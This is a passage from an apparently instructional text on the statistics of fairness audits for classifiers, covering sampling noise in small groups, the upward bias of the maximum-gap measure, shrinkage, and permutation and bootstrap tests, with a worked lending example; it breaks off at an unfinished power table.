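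Even with only 18 positives, both intervals for 12 out of 18 lie entirely below the rates for women and men, because the difference is so large. Some caution is still needed, since the worst of many small groups will often look bad by chance. Such a group is also easy to leave out. McConvey and colleagues report that calibrating the model narrowed the gender gap in TPR, measured between women and men, from 0.055 to 0.035. But with the students of unknown gender included, the pairwise gap grew from 0.264 to 0.299.

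Another approach is to stabilise the rate by adding pseudo-counts, which are imaginary people. Adding one approval and one refusal turns five out of five into six out of seven, or 0.86. An auditor can also choose pseudo-counts that match the overall rate. Adding ten imaginary repayers to group C at the overall rate of 0.804 gives (35 + 8.04)/60 = 0.717, so the deviation shrinks from −0.104 to −0.087. These estimates vary less, but they are biased towards zero, most strongly for the smallest groups. A group with no positives would get a deviation of exactly zero, so anyone who uses pseudo-counts should also publish n_a, or readers may mistake missing data for equal treatment.

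### How unstable measured gaps are in practice

Jourdan and colleagues measured this instability directly. They drew 50 samples each of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies from a collection of about 400,000 found online. For each of the 200 samples, they trained a language model on 70% of the biographies to predict the person's occupation and tested it on the other 30%. Every sample had the same mix of genders and occupations as the full collection, so the samples varied less by chance than ordinary random samples would.

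The results for surgeons, of whom 15% were women, were especially unstable. In most samples the model recognised female surgeons less often than male ones, but in some samples of 10,000 and 20,000 it recognised them more often. A company with one such dataset could have concluded that its model was biased against men. Binomial sampling error explains much of this instability. A sample of 10,000 contained 51 female surgeons, of whom about 15 were in the test set. With a TPR of 0.7, the standard error of a TPR estimated from 15 people is 0.12. In a sample of 120,000, the test set would have about 185 female surgeons and the standard error would be 0.03.

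For small samples, Jourdan and colleagues recommend comparing how often the model assigns an occupation to men and to women, whatever their real occupation, because this difference varied far less than the true-positive-rate gap. It probably varied less partly because it is smaller. Surgeons wrote only about 3% of the biographies, so the model labels only a small share of men or women as surgeons, and the difference between those shares is also small. The difference is also a form of demographic parity, so it measures something other than the true-positive-rate gap. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a metric by sample size may be inappropriate.

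Another limitation of the experiment is that each sample produced a new model, so the spread combines sampling error in the test data with real differences between the models. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, separated the two. They used eight datasets, covering subjects such as income, home-equity credit and bar exams, and drew samples of 1,000 records 10,000 times. They trained a new classifier on every sample in one version of the experiment, and measured a single trained classifier on every sample in the other. Equal opportunity and the other fairness measures varied widely in both versions, so a measured gap can change a great deal even when the model stays the same.

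Suppose a sample of 1,000 is split evenly between two groups and half of each group is positive, which leaves 250 positives per group. If both TPRs are 0.8, the standard error of their difference is 0.036, and the measured difference would fall between −0.07 and +0.07 in 95% of samples. If only a tenth of each group is positive, the range widens to about ±0.16.

The same problem can stop an audit from reaching any conclusion. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, trained a model to predict reoffending among young people in Catalonia, using 20% of their 4,652 records for testing. They examined 41 groups, defined by sex, age, origin and province, each with at least 100 people in the test set. They measured calibration and how well the model ranked reoffenders above others, and found the uncertainty so high that reliable statements about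 fairness were "near-impossible". The TPR would have been similarly uncertain. About a third of the young people reoffended, so a group of 100 would have some 34 positives, and a TPR of 0.8 would have a margin of ±0.13.

Petersen and colleagues repeated the analysis on depression diagnoses in a national health registry, with a test set of about 160,000 people and at least 2,000 in every group. This time they could show clear differences between groups. They conclude that broad representation of groups matters at least as much in the test set as in the training set, and they recommend publishing a separate interval for each group so that experts can judge the differences themselves. That seems right, but a group's deviation from the overall rate still needs its own standard error, because the overall rate includes that group.

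### Errors that more data does not remove

The errors described so far all shrink as the number of positives grows, but others stay the same size. When those errors are present, a larger sample narrows the interval around an estimate that is still wrong.

**Wrong labels.** Suppose a lender's records wrongly list some defaulters as having repaid, perhaps because its system counts loans that it sold to another company as repaid. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that the measured TPR is then a mixture of the group's real TPR and its false-positive rate:

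$$\text{measured TPR}_a = (1-e_a)\,\text{TPR}_a + e_a\,\text{FPR}_a,$$

where e_a is the share of the group's recorded positives who are really negative. Take two groups that both have a TPR of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. In one group every recorded repayment is genuine, so the measured TPR is 0.80. In the other, 15% of the recorded repayers actually defaulted, and the measured TPR is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71. The auditor would see a gap of nine percentage points between groups that the classifier treats identically, and would see it more clearly with every extra record.

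Mistakes in the other direction don't always bias the TPR. If the lender wrongly records some repayers as defaulters at random, the remaining repayers are still a random selection of the real ones. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the TPR then stays the same, even if the group is also under-represented in the data. The estimate only becomes less precise. Losing 30% of group C's repayers would leave 35 people and raise the standard error of its TPR from 0.065 to 0.077. But both results assume that the mistakes are unrelated to the applicant's features. If the lender mainly mislabels the kind of repayers whom the classifier refuses, the measured TPR will be too high.

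The lender has repayment data only for people its old procedure approved. Suppose that in one group 100 people would repay, the old procedure approved 60 of them, and the new classifier would approve 54 of those 60 but only 16 of the other 40. The true TPR is 0.70, but the lender measures 54/60 = 0.90. In a second group, the old procedure approved 90 of the 100 people who would repay, and the new classifier would approve 81 of those 90 and 4 of the other 10. The lender again measures 0.90, although the true TPR is 0.85. It therefore measures no gap between the groups, when the true gap is 15 percentage points. To detect the gap, the lender would have to approve some people it would normally refuse, or get repayment data from elsewhere.

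**Guessed group membership.** Auditors who have no data on race sometimes infer it from names and addresses. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which usually makes deviations look smaller. If 60% of the repayers whom the auditor assigns to group C belong to it, and the others are typical of the remaining customers, the measured TPR is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.744, and the deviation shrinks from −0.104 to −0.060. Deviations can also look larger if the guesses are worse for some kinds of people, such as group members who live in richer areas and whom the classifier approves more often.

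**Biased or contaminated samples.** A sample taken from one city describes that city, however large it is. Data can also contain records that somebody has entered carelessly or altered on purpose. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, calculated how far this can shift a fixed classifier's TPR. If a fraction α of the data is corrupt and the group's positives make up a fraction r of all the clean data, the measured TPR changes by at most

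$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)\,r+\alpha}.$$

With 1% corrupt data, the limit is about 4 percentage points for a group whose positives make up a quarter of all records, and 67 points for the group in the sample-size example, whose positives make up only 0.5%. These figures assume the worst case, where every bad record is chosen to distort one group's rate as much as possible. Accidental errors would normally do much less damage. But the limit does not depend on sample size, and it is largest for the groups whose rates are hardest to measure.

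To handle unrepresentative data, Ehyaei and colleagues propose calculating the largest gap over all populations within a chosen distance of the sample. People in those populations can have different incomes or debts from those in the data, but their labels and groups stay as recorded. The method can therefore protect an auditor against a change in who applies, but not against wrong labels or guessed groups.

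## Why the measured gap tends to be too large

Suppose an auditor drew many fresh samples for one fixed classifier. Some samples would put a group's deviation too high and others too low, so the average deviation would be right. But the average empirical gap would still be larger than the population gap, by an amount called the upward bias.

The bias arises because Δ is the largest absolute deviation across groups. If a group's true deviation is zero, one sample might give +0.05 and another −0.05. These deviations average zero, but their absolute values average 0.05. Taking the maximum adds to the bias because it tends to select the groups with the largest errors, which are usually the small ones.

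The same effect distorts league tables. In *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) re-analysed death rates for 152 English NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. They found that rates varied more among small trusts than among large ones, as we would expect from chance. A small trust is therefore more likely to appear at either end of the table, even if its care is ordinary.

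### The argument from Jensen's inequality

A convex function is one whose graph never bends downwards, such as the absolute value. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average, so 𝔼|X| ≥ |𝔼X| for any random quantity X. Let b be the group with the largest deviation in the population. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\Delta] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}|\hat D_b| \;\ge\; |\mathbb{E}\hat D_b| \;=\; |D_b| \;=\; \Delta.$$

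The first inequality holds because the largest absolute deviation in a sample is at least as large as group b's. The second is Jensen's inequality. The equality after it holds because each estimated deviation is correct on average. Lum and colleagues use the same argument for the largest deviation from the unweighted mean of the group rates.

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, studied the general problem of estimating the largest of several averages from noisy data. The bias disappears only if the option that is truly best comes out on top in every sample. For the fairness gap, this means that the same group, deviating in the same direction, has to determine the gap every time.

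The bias affects the gap and not the individual deviations. If the lender had decided in advance to look only at group C and had kept the sign of that group's deviation, the estimate would be right on average.

Other measures that can't be negative have the same problem. One is *ABROCA*, the area between two groups' performance curves. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) found in simulations that ABROCA could be fairly high in small samples even when there was no true difference between the groups.

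### A lender with no true gap

Suppose the lender's classifier is perfectly fair, with a true TPR of 0.80 in all three groups, and the sample again contains 700, 250 and 50 repayers. The formula for equal TPRs gives group C's deviation a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.95 \times \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{50}} = 0.055.$$

If a quantity follows a bell curve centred on zero, its average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard error.

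| Group | Repayers | True deviation | Standard error | Average absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| B | 250 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.044 |

The empirical gap is never smaller than group C's absolute deviation, so it averages at least 0.044 although the population gap is zero.

The exact average is only slightly higher. The three deviations, weighted by group share, always sum to zero. Group A's deviation is therefore at most 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 times the larger of the other two, and group A can never determine the gap. That leaves the larger of |D̂_B| and |D̂_C|, which can be rewritten as

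$$\max(|\hat D_B|, |\hat D_C|) = \tfrac12\left(|\hat D_B+\hat D_C| + |\hat D_B-\hat D_C|\right).$$

The standard errors of the sum and the difference are 0.057 and 0.062, so the average gap is 0.80 × (0.057 + 0.062)/2 = 0.047. With ten times as many repayers in every group, it would be 0.015.

An auditor who applies a fixed limit will therefore flag many fair classifiers as unfair. With a limit of 0.05, this lender would fail the audit more than a third of the time. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes the same problem for groups that combine several attributes, such as race, gender and age. Standard audits often flag these groups because of noise, and rigid thresholds miss real disparities in larger groups.

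### What the size of the bias depends on

**The number of groups.** Suppose the lender's 1,000 repayers all have a true TPR of 0.80 and the auditor divides them into equal groups. The normal approximation gives these averages:

| Groups | Repayers per group | Average empirical gap when the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.12 |

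From row to row, the groups get smaller, so each rate is noisier, and there are more of them, so it is more likely that at least one rate has a large error. Increasing the number of groups has a considerable effect by itself. The absolute deviation for one group of 50 averages 0.044, but the largest of 20 such deviations averages 0.12.

The bias shrinks as the true gap grows. For a single group, it is 0.80 standard errors if the true deviation is zero, 0.17 if the true deviation is one standard error from zero, and 0.02 if it is two. This is because taking the absolute value distorts an estimate only when it has the wrong sign. If group C's true TPR were 0.60 and everyone else's 0.81, its deviation of −0.20 would be about three standard errors from zero. Almost every sample would give it a negative deviation and make it the worst group, so overestimates and underestimates of its deviation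 would carry through to the gap and cancel out on average.

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, calculated the bias exactly for two groups by summing over every possible pair of counts. One group's TPR was 0.50, and the other's was 0.50 or 0.55. The figures below give the bias in the absolute difference between the two TPRs, in percentage points. Because one group is four times the size of the other, the bias in Δ is 0.8 times these figures.

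| Positives in each group | Bias when the true difference is 0 | Bias when the true difference is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| 100 and 400 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 2.0 | 0.04 |

When the groups' true-positive rates are equal, quadrupling the data halves the bias in the measured gap. The bias falls much faster when the rates differ by 5 points, because the estimated difference soon becomes unlikely to have the wrong sign.

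Because the bias depends on the true gap, it doesn't cancel when an auditor compares two models. Suppose a lender replaces a model whose TPRs differ by 5 points with one whose TPRs are equal, and measures both on 500 positives from one group and 2,000 from the other. The measured gap averages 5.04 points for the old model and 1.99 for the new one, so the lender sees an average improvement of about 3 points instead of 5. Ceross and Zhu work through the reverse case, in which an update makes a fair model unfair and the audit understates the increase in the gap by the same amount. Averaging audits over ten periods reduces the standard deviation to 32% of its original value but doesn't reduce the bias.

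### Correcting the variance between groups

The most thorough study of this bias in fairness audits is probably still the 2022 paper by Lum and colleagues. In their first simulation, they split 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups. They spaced the groups' true rates evenly between a lower limit and 0.9, drew each group's number of successes from a binomial distribution, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. They tried several lower limits, including 0.9, which makes all the true rates equal.

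Lum and colleagues tested six summaries of the differences between groups, including the pairwise gap, the largest deviation and the variance, and all six came out too high on average. The bias grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands when the true disparities are the same. Lum and colleagues point out that the bias grew steadily because they split the same people into more and smaller groups of equal size, and that a few groups of very unequal size could have more bias than many equal ones.

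Of the six summaries, the variance is the only one for which they found a simple formula for the bias. If Y_k is the measured rate of group k, μ_k its true rate, σ_k its standard error and K the number of groups, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{variance of the } Y_k] = \text{variance of the } \mu_k + \frac1K\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

The noise enlarges the measured gap by adding the average squared standard error. When every true rate is 0.9, this addition is 0.00009 with 5 groups and 0.0027 with 150. The second figure corresponds to a typical difference of about 5 percentage points between groups with the same true rate.

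**The corrected estimator.** Since the formula gives the bias, an auditor can subtract it:

1. Compute the variance of the measured group rates.
2. Estimate each group's squared standard error as Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k.
3. Subtract the average of these squared standard errors from the variance.
4. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.

For the lender, the variance of the three TPRs is 0.0037 and the average squared standard error is 0.0017, so the corrected variance is 0.0020. By this estimate, noise accounts for nearly half of the measured variance. The statistician William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers have long used it to combine the results of medical and other studies. The estimator is unbiased before step 4 if the estimates of the squared standard errors are unbiased.

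**The double-corrected estimator.** The auditor also needs an interval, and the usual choice is the bootstrap. Lum and colleagues found that the corrected estimator fails here, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. The measured rate Y_k already differs from μ_k by chance. A bootstrap sample then draws n_k people from a group whose rate is Y_k, so its rate differs from Y_k by chance as well. Adding the two layers gives

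$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_k^*) = \left(2-\frac{1}{n_k}\right)\times\frac{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}{n_k},$$

where Y*_k is the rate in the bootstrap sample. This is almost twice the original variance. The double-corrected estimator therefore computes the variance of the rates in each bootstrap sample and subtracts the average of this larger quantity, with Y*_k in place of μ_k. For a group like C, with a rate of 0.70 among 50 people, it subtracts 0.0083 instead of 0.0042 before averaging over the groups.

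Lum and colleagues tested the three estimators on 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups either had 50 people each or ranged in size from 10 to 90, and their true rates were either all 0.8 or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulated datasets in which a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance.

| Groups | Uncorrected | Corrected | Double-corrected |
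|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal rates | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Unequal sizes, equal rates | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Equal sizes, unequal rates | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal sizes, unequal rates | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

When all groups had the same true rate, the true variance between them was zero, and neither the ordinary bootstrap interval nor the interval from the corrected estimator ever contained it. The double-corrected interval contained it more often than the nominal 95%, probably because an interval for a variance can miss zero only by being too high.

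Their example with real data used the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured its TPR on the rest by race (5 groups) and by age (8 groups). White people made up 86% of the test set, American Indian and Eskimo people 0.9%, and people over 85 0.1%, or about 15 people. Only those who earned more than $50,000 count towards the TPR, so some of the rates were based on very few people.

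The uncorrected intervals for the variance in TPR excluded zero for both race and age, so an auditor would have reported a clear disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero, which shows that the uncorrected analysis made the disparity look far more certain than the data could support. The model may still treat the groups unequally, since 15 elderly people are too few to detect even quite a large difference.

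The correction applies to the variance and doesn't carry over directly to Δ. The variance also counts every group equally and does not identify the worst-treated one, so an auditor who wants the largest deviation needs another measure.

Bootstrap intervals for absolute gaps can fail just as badly. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits in which an update increased the gap from 0 to 5 points, with 500 and 2,000 positives in each of ten periods. The ordinary 95% bootstrap interval contained the true increase in only 12% of the audits. A variant that reflects the interval's endpoints about the estimate raised this to 69%. The variant isn't a general remedy, because in another set of simulated audits it lowered coverage from 92% to 85% and increased the number of wrong conclusions from 3 to 43.

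### Correcting the gap itself

No estimator of Δ is unbiased for every set of true TPRs. With binomial counts, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in the true TPRs, so it changes smoothly as they change. Δ has a kink wherever a deviation passes through zero or one group overtakes another as the worst, so no polynomial can equal it everywhere. Van Hasselt cites proofs of the same result for the largest of several means under normal and other common distributions.

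The simplest remedy is to show readers how large a gap to expect from noise alone. The auditor sets every group's TPR to the overall rate, draws random counts of approvals for groups of 700, 250 and 50, and computes the gap. Repeating this several thousand times gives an average gap of about 0.047 for the lender. Publishing this figure beside the measured gap of 0.104 lets readers compare the two. Auditors can use permutation tests to make a formal decision from a similar comparison. Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, propose a version that tests one group at a time, comparing its score with the scores that a reference group's error rates would produce at the same sample size.

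The bias shrinks as the true gap grows, so subtracting 0.047 and reporting a gap of 0.057 would be right only if the true gap were near zero. If the lender's measured rates happened to be the true ones, the empirical gap would average about 0.109, a bias of only 0.005. A bootstrap correction treats the measured rates as the true ones, so it would lower the lender's gap only to about 0.099. This correction is far too small if the classifier is actually fair.

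Medical statisticians have the same problem when they search a trial for the subgroup that benefits most from a treatment. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) perturbs the estimates many times, reselects the winning subgroup each time, and subtracts the average amount by which chance inflated the winner's estimate. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (2026) uses a bootstrap method by Guo and He that gives a lower limit for the largest effect. It also shows that if five subgroups tie for the largest effect, an ordinary 95% lower limit holds only 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time. A perfectly fair classifier is an extreme case, because all its deviations tie at zero. Both methods could probably be adapted to the fairness gap, but they would need testing on small groups first.

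The auditor can also split the data, using one half to find the worst group and the direction of its deviation, and the other half to measure that deviation. Van Hasselt proved that this kind of estimate is never too large on average. It is too small on average whenever the auditor might pick the wrong group from the first half, and in some problems this error is larger than the upward bias it replaces. Splitting also leaves the lender with only about 25 repayers from group C to measure.

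### Shrinking the group rates

Instead of correcting the gap, an auditor can make the group rates less noisy before comparing them. A hierarchical model assumes that the groups' true TPRs scatter around a common centre, and uses all the groups to estimate how widely. It then pulls each measured rate towards the centre, which statisticians call shrinkage:

$$\text{shrunk TPR}_a = w_a\,\widehat{\text{TPR}}_a + (1-w_a)\,\widehat{\text{TPR}}, \qquad w_a = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_a^2}.$$

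Here s_a is the standard error of group a's rate, and τ² is the variance of the true rates. The weight is close to 1 for a precisely measured group, so its estimate hardly moves, and close to 0 for a noisy one, so its estimate ends up near the centre.

For the lender, the corrected variance of 0.0020 can serve as τ². The weights are then 0.91 for group A, 0.75 for group B and 0.33 for group C. Group C's TPR moves from 0.70 to 0.77, so its deviation from the overall rate of 0.804 shrinks from −0.104 to −0.034. The shrinkage has about the same effect as adding 100 imaginary repayers with the overall approval rate. Three groups are far too few to estimate τ² reliably, so these numbers only illustrate the method.

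Shrinkage works better with many groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) recommended a hierarchical model for groups that combine several attributes, because it gave more stable fairness estimates than raw rates when data were sparse. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested several forms of shrinkage on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They used about 74,000 hospital admissions as the ground truth, repeatedly drew samples of 5,000, and divided each sample into 32 groups by race, age and gender. A quarter of the groups had fewer than 10 patients.

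All three shrinkage methods the paper tested were much more accurate than raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The paper's own method pulls each group's estimate towards a prediction based on the group's race, age, gender and medical history, instead of towards one overall rate. It also gave intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones without losing coverage. The paper detected no variation in false-negative rates (and hence in TPRs) between groups, but warned that the samples were too small for this to be evidence of equal performance.

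Later work has mostly refined the centre and the strength of the pull:

- *SureMap* (2024) tunes the amount of shrinkage from the data and can combine results from several organisations that use the same kind of model. Data from even one additional organisation made the estimates more accurate.
- Briscoe and colleagues add a few imaginary people to each group, with the same mix of correct and incorrect predictions as everyone outside it. They drew a million small samples at each size from 5 to 150 people, for each of ten groups, and the adjustment reduced the average squared error in every comparison. Between 5 and 20 imaginary people worked well.
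- *MESD* (2026), a measure of whether a model's explanations are equally stable across groups, has shrinkage built in, with a weight of n/(n + λ) for a group of n people and a chosen constant λ.
- Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, first use cheap automatic grades to make each group's estimate more precise and then shrink it. An extension also uses similarities between related groups. On a benchmark and on human-graded conversations, their estimates were more accurate than unshrunk ones.

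These methods aim to estimate each group's rate well, but the largest deviation computed from the shrunk rates tends to be too small, because those rates are less spread out than the true rates. An auditor can avoid this by using the hierarchical model to generate many plausible sets of true TPRs, computing the gap for each set and averaging the results. If the model's assumptions hold, this average is neither too high nor too low overall.

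### What shrinkage can hide

If the classifier really approves only 70% of group C's good borrowers, a weight of 0.33 would shrink the deviation to about −0.034 on average, and the audit would understate a real harm by about two-thirds.

This happened with the hospital death rates that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, publishes on its Hospital Compare website. Medicare's statistical model pulled every hospital's estimate towards a single overall rate, and small hospitals appeared no more dangerous than large ones. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) found that this was an artefact of the model. Small hospitals did have higher death rates, but each had so few patients that the model mostly replaced the hospital's own record with the national average.

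The mistake was to assume that a hospital's true death rate is unrelated to its size. The same assumption is doubtful for classifiers, because a developer usually has less training data from a small group, so the classifier may recognise that group's good borrowers less often. The remedy proposed for hospitals was to shrink each hospital's estimated death rate towards those of similar-sized hospitals. An auditor could do the same with groups, or use predictions from several characteristics, as Herlihy and colleagues do. But the choice of what to shrink towards matters most for the smallest groups, where Kawano and colleagues note that their model's assumptions are weakest.

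As with pseudo-counts, an auditor who shrinks the rates should also publish the raw counts, which for group C are 35 approvals out of 50.

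## Deciding whether a measured gap is real

An auditor who measures a gap of 0.104 on fresh data could ask whether the population gap is above zero, or whether it is below a tolerance such as 0.05. These questions need different tests, and the lender's 1,000 repayers may be too few to answer either.

A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, which the auditor keeps unless the data make it hard to believe. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An auditor who tests at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, this happens in about 5% of samples.

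### Testing each group against everyone else

A group's deviation is zero exactly when the group has the same TPR as everyone outside it, so an auditor can test for a deviation by comparing those two rates. The usual statistic is their difference divided by its standard error:

$$z_a = \frac{\widehat{\text{TPR}}_a-\widehat{\text{TPR}}_{-a}}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_a}+\frac{1}{n-n_a}\right)}}.$$

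Here p̂ is the overall TPR, 0.804, because both groups have the same rate under the null hypothesis. If it is true, z falls between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of samples.

| Group | TPR | TPR of everyone else | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.820 | 0.767 | 1.95 | 0.052 |
| B | 0.780 | 0.812 | −1.10 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.700 | 0.809 | −1.90 | 0.057 |

None of the groups differs significantly from the others at the 5% level. The threshold should be even stricter, because running three tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a difference would be significant only if its p-value were below 0.017, which corresponds to a z beyond ±2.39.

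Group C has by far the largest deviation, but group A gives slightly stronger evidence of a difference because its deviation, though only 0.016, comes from 700 people. The tests also overlap, since "everyone else" for group A means groups B and C, so a low rate in group C helps make group A's rate look high.

The z for group C is further from zero than its earlier interval implies, because that interval used the group's own rate of 0.70, which gives a larger variance than the shared rate of 0.804. With the larger variance, z would be −1.66, and the conclusion would be the same.

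### A bound for all groups at once

The tests do not say how large the population gap could be. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that covers all groups together and assumes nothing about their TPRs:

1. The gap depends on K group TPRs and the overall TPR, which makes K + 1 rates. The auditor chooses a total failure probability δ and allows each rate δ/(K + 1) of it.
2. For a rate measured on m people, setting 2e^(−2mε²) equal to δ/(K + 1) gives a margin of ε = √(ln(2(K+1)/δ)/2m).
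3. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). All K + 1 estimates are therefore within their margins with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. The error in a deviation is at most the sum of the margins for the group's rate and the overall rate. The largest absolute deviation can't be wrong by more than the largest error in any deviation.

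If n_min is the number of positives in the smallest group, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2(K+1)/\delta)}{2\,n_{\min}}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2(K+1)/\delta)}{2\,n}}.$$

For the lender, K = 3, δ = 0.05 and n_min = 50. The two terms are 0.225 and 0.050, so the margin is about 0.28, and the population gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.38. The auditor can get narrower limits from Bonferroni-corrected intervals, either exact binomial intervals for the four rates or normal intervals for the three deviations.

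| Method | Group C's deviation | Largest population gap not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −0.38 to +0.17 | 0.38 |
| Exact binomial | −0.32 to +0.08 | 0.32 |
| Normal approximation | −0.25 to +0.05 | 0.25 |

Hoeffding's limits are again the widest. The normal limits are the narrowest, partly because they account for the overlap between group C and the overall rate, but they are less reliable for a group of 50. The gap could be zero under all three methods. Ten times as many repayers in every group would reduce the Hoeffding margin to 0.087. The formula holds only if the developer fixed the classifier before seeing these records, because a classifier fitted to them needs a wider bound.

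### Permutation tests

A permutation test asks how often a gap this large would appear if group membership had nothing to do with approval. The lender would carry it out as follows:

1. Take the 1,000 repayers and the classifier's decision on each.
2. Shuffle the group labels, so that 700 randomly chosen people count as group A, 250 as group B and 50 as group C.
3. Compute the fairness gap with the shuffled labels.
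4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Report the share of shuffles with a gap of at least 0.104. This is the p-value.

For the lender, the p-value is 0.067. It needs no further correction because the test already takes the maximum deviation over all three groups in each shuffle. But this is in effect a test of group C, since random shuffles almost never give the two larger groups a deviation of 0.104. The auditor could instead divide each deviation by its standard error before taking the maximum, which makes large and small groups comparable. Group A would then determine the result, with a p-value of about 0.12. The auditor should choose between the two versions before looking at the data.

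DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, warn that permutation tests often test a different null hypothesis from the one the user intends. They are exact for a "strong" null hypothesis, under which the groups' data come from identical distributions. Auditors usually care about a "weak" one, under which the groups have the same TPR but may differ in other ways.

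A permutation test can reject equality too often if the auditor shuffles group labels across the whole dataset, including people whose true outcome is negative. Suppose two groups each have 200 people and a TPR of 0.90, but one group has 160 positives and the other has 40. After shuffling, each group has about 100 positives. The difference between two rates varies less when each is measured on 100 people than when one is measured on 160 and the other on 40, so the shuffled differences tend to be too small and the observed difference looks unusual. In 10,000 simulations of this case, DiCiccio and colleagues found that the test wrongly rejected equality 12% of the time at a nominal 5% level. An ordinary bootstrap did so 11% of the time.

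They fix this by studentising the statistic, or dividing the difference by an estimate of its standard error, in both the real data and every shuffle. This reduced the false rejection rate to 4.9%. They also examined FairTest, an open-source auditing package whose permutation test lacked this step. In simulated data where a protected attribute was uncorrelated with a model's errors, FairTest reported a correlation 75% of the time at the 5% level.

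The lender avoids the problem by shuffling only repayers. Each record is then an approval or a refusal, and if all groups have the same TPR, their records are interchangeable. The null hypothesis is therefore that the population gap is exactly zero. Rejecting it would show that at least one group's TPR differs, but not which group's, or whether the gap exceeds a given tolerance.

### Bootstrap audits

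To get a confidence interval for the gap, an auditor might use the ordinary bootstrap, which treats the measured deviations as the true ones. It works in large samples when one group's deviation is clearly the largest and far from zero, because the gap then depends only on that deviation.

The bootstrap fails when every group's true deviation is zero. Suppose one group's measured deviation is one standard error above zero. Since the true deviation is zero, the error in the measured absolute deviation can only be positive. But the bootstrap resamples around the measured deviation, so its simulated errors can be positive or negative. The middle 95% of the resampled absolute values also starts slightly above zero, so the interval misses the true value. More data does not help, because the measured deviation and the standard error shrink together.

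A similar problem arises when groups tie for the largest true deviation. One group leads in the sample by chance, and resampling preserves that lead as if it were a true difference, so the bootstrap underestimates how much chance has inflated the maximum.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, bound every group's signed deviation simultaneously instead of bootstrapping the gap itself. In each resample, the auditor subtracts each group's measured deviation from its resampled one, scales the difference to account for the group's size, and records the largest value over all groups. The auditor then uses a high percentile of these maxima to set the margin for every group. The margins hold for all groups at once, so they hold for whichever group is worst, even when groups tie.

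For the lender, this kind of calculation would give margins of about 2.31 standard errors, slightly less than Bonferroni's 2.39 because the three deviations are correlated. The interval for group C's deviation would then run from −0.25 to +0.04.

The guarantee holds only in large samples. In one simulation by Cherian and Candès, bounds designed to all hold in 90% of trials did so in 81% of trials with 200 records and 88% with 1,600. Estimates for very small groups vary so much that the bootstrap cannot reliably estimate the maximum. The method therefore stops adjusting the scale for groups below a chosen share of the data, such as 1%, which leaves them with very wide margins.

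The same paper distinguishes between certifying a group (showing that its disparity is acceptable) and flagging it (showing that its disparity is too large). Cherian and Candès consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, but only the expected share of flags that are false. They applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, using records of 6,781 people. With the expected share of false flags limited to 10%, they flagged nearly every group of people under 25 as having a false-positive rate at least five percentage points above average.

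### Power

The lender's tests found no significant difference, but they could easily have missed a serious one. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. The table gives the approximate power of the z-test for group C at the 5% level, assuming the group makes up 5% of all repayers and everyone else's TPR is 0.81.

| True shortfall in group C's TPR | 50 repayers from C | 200 | 500 |
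|---|---|---|---|
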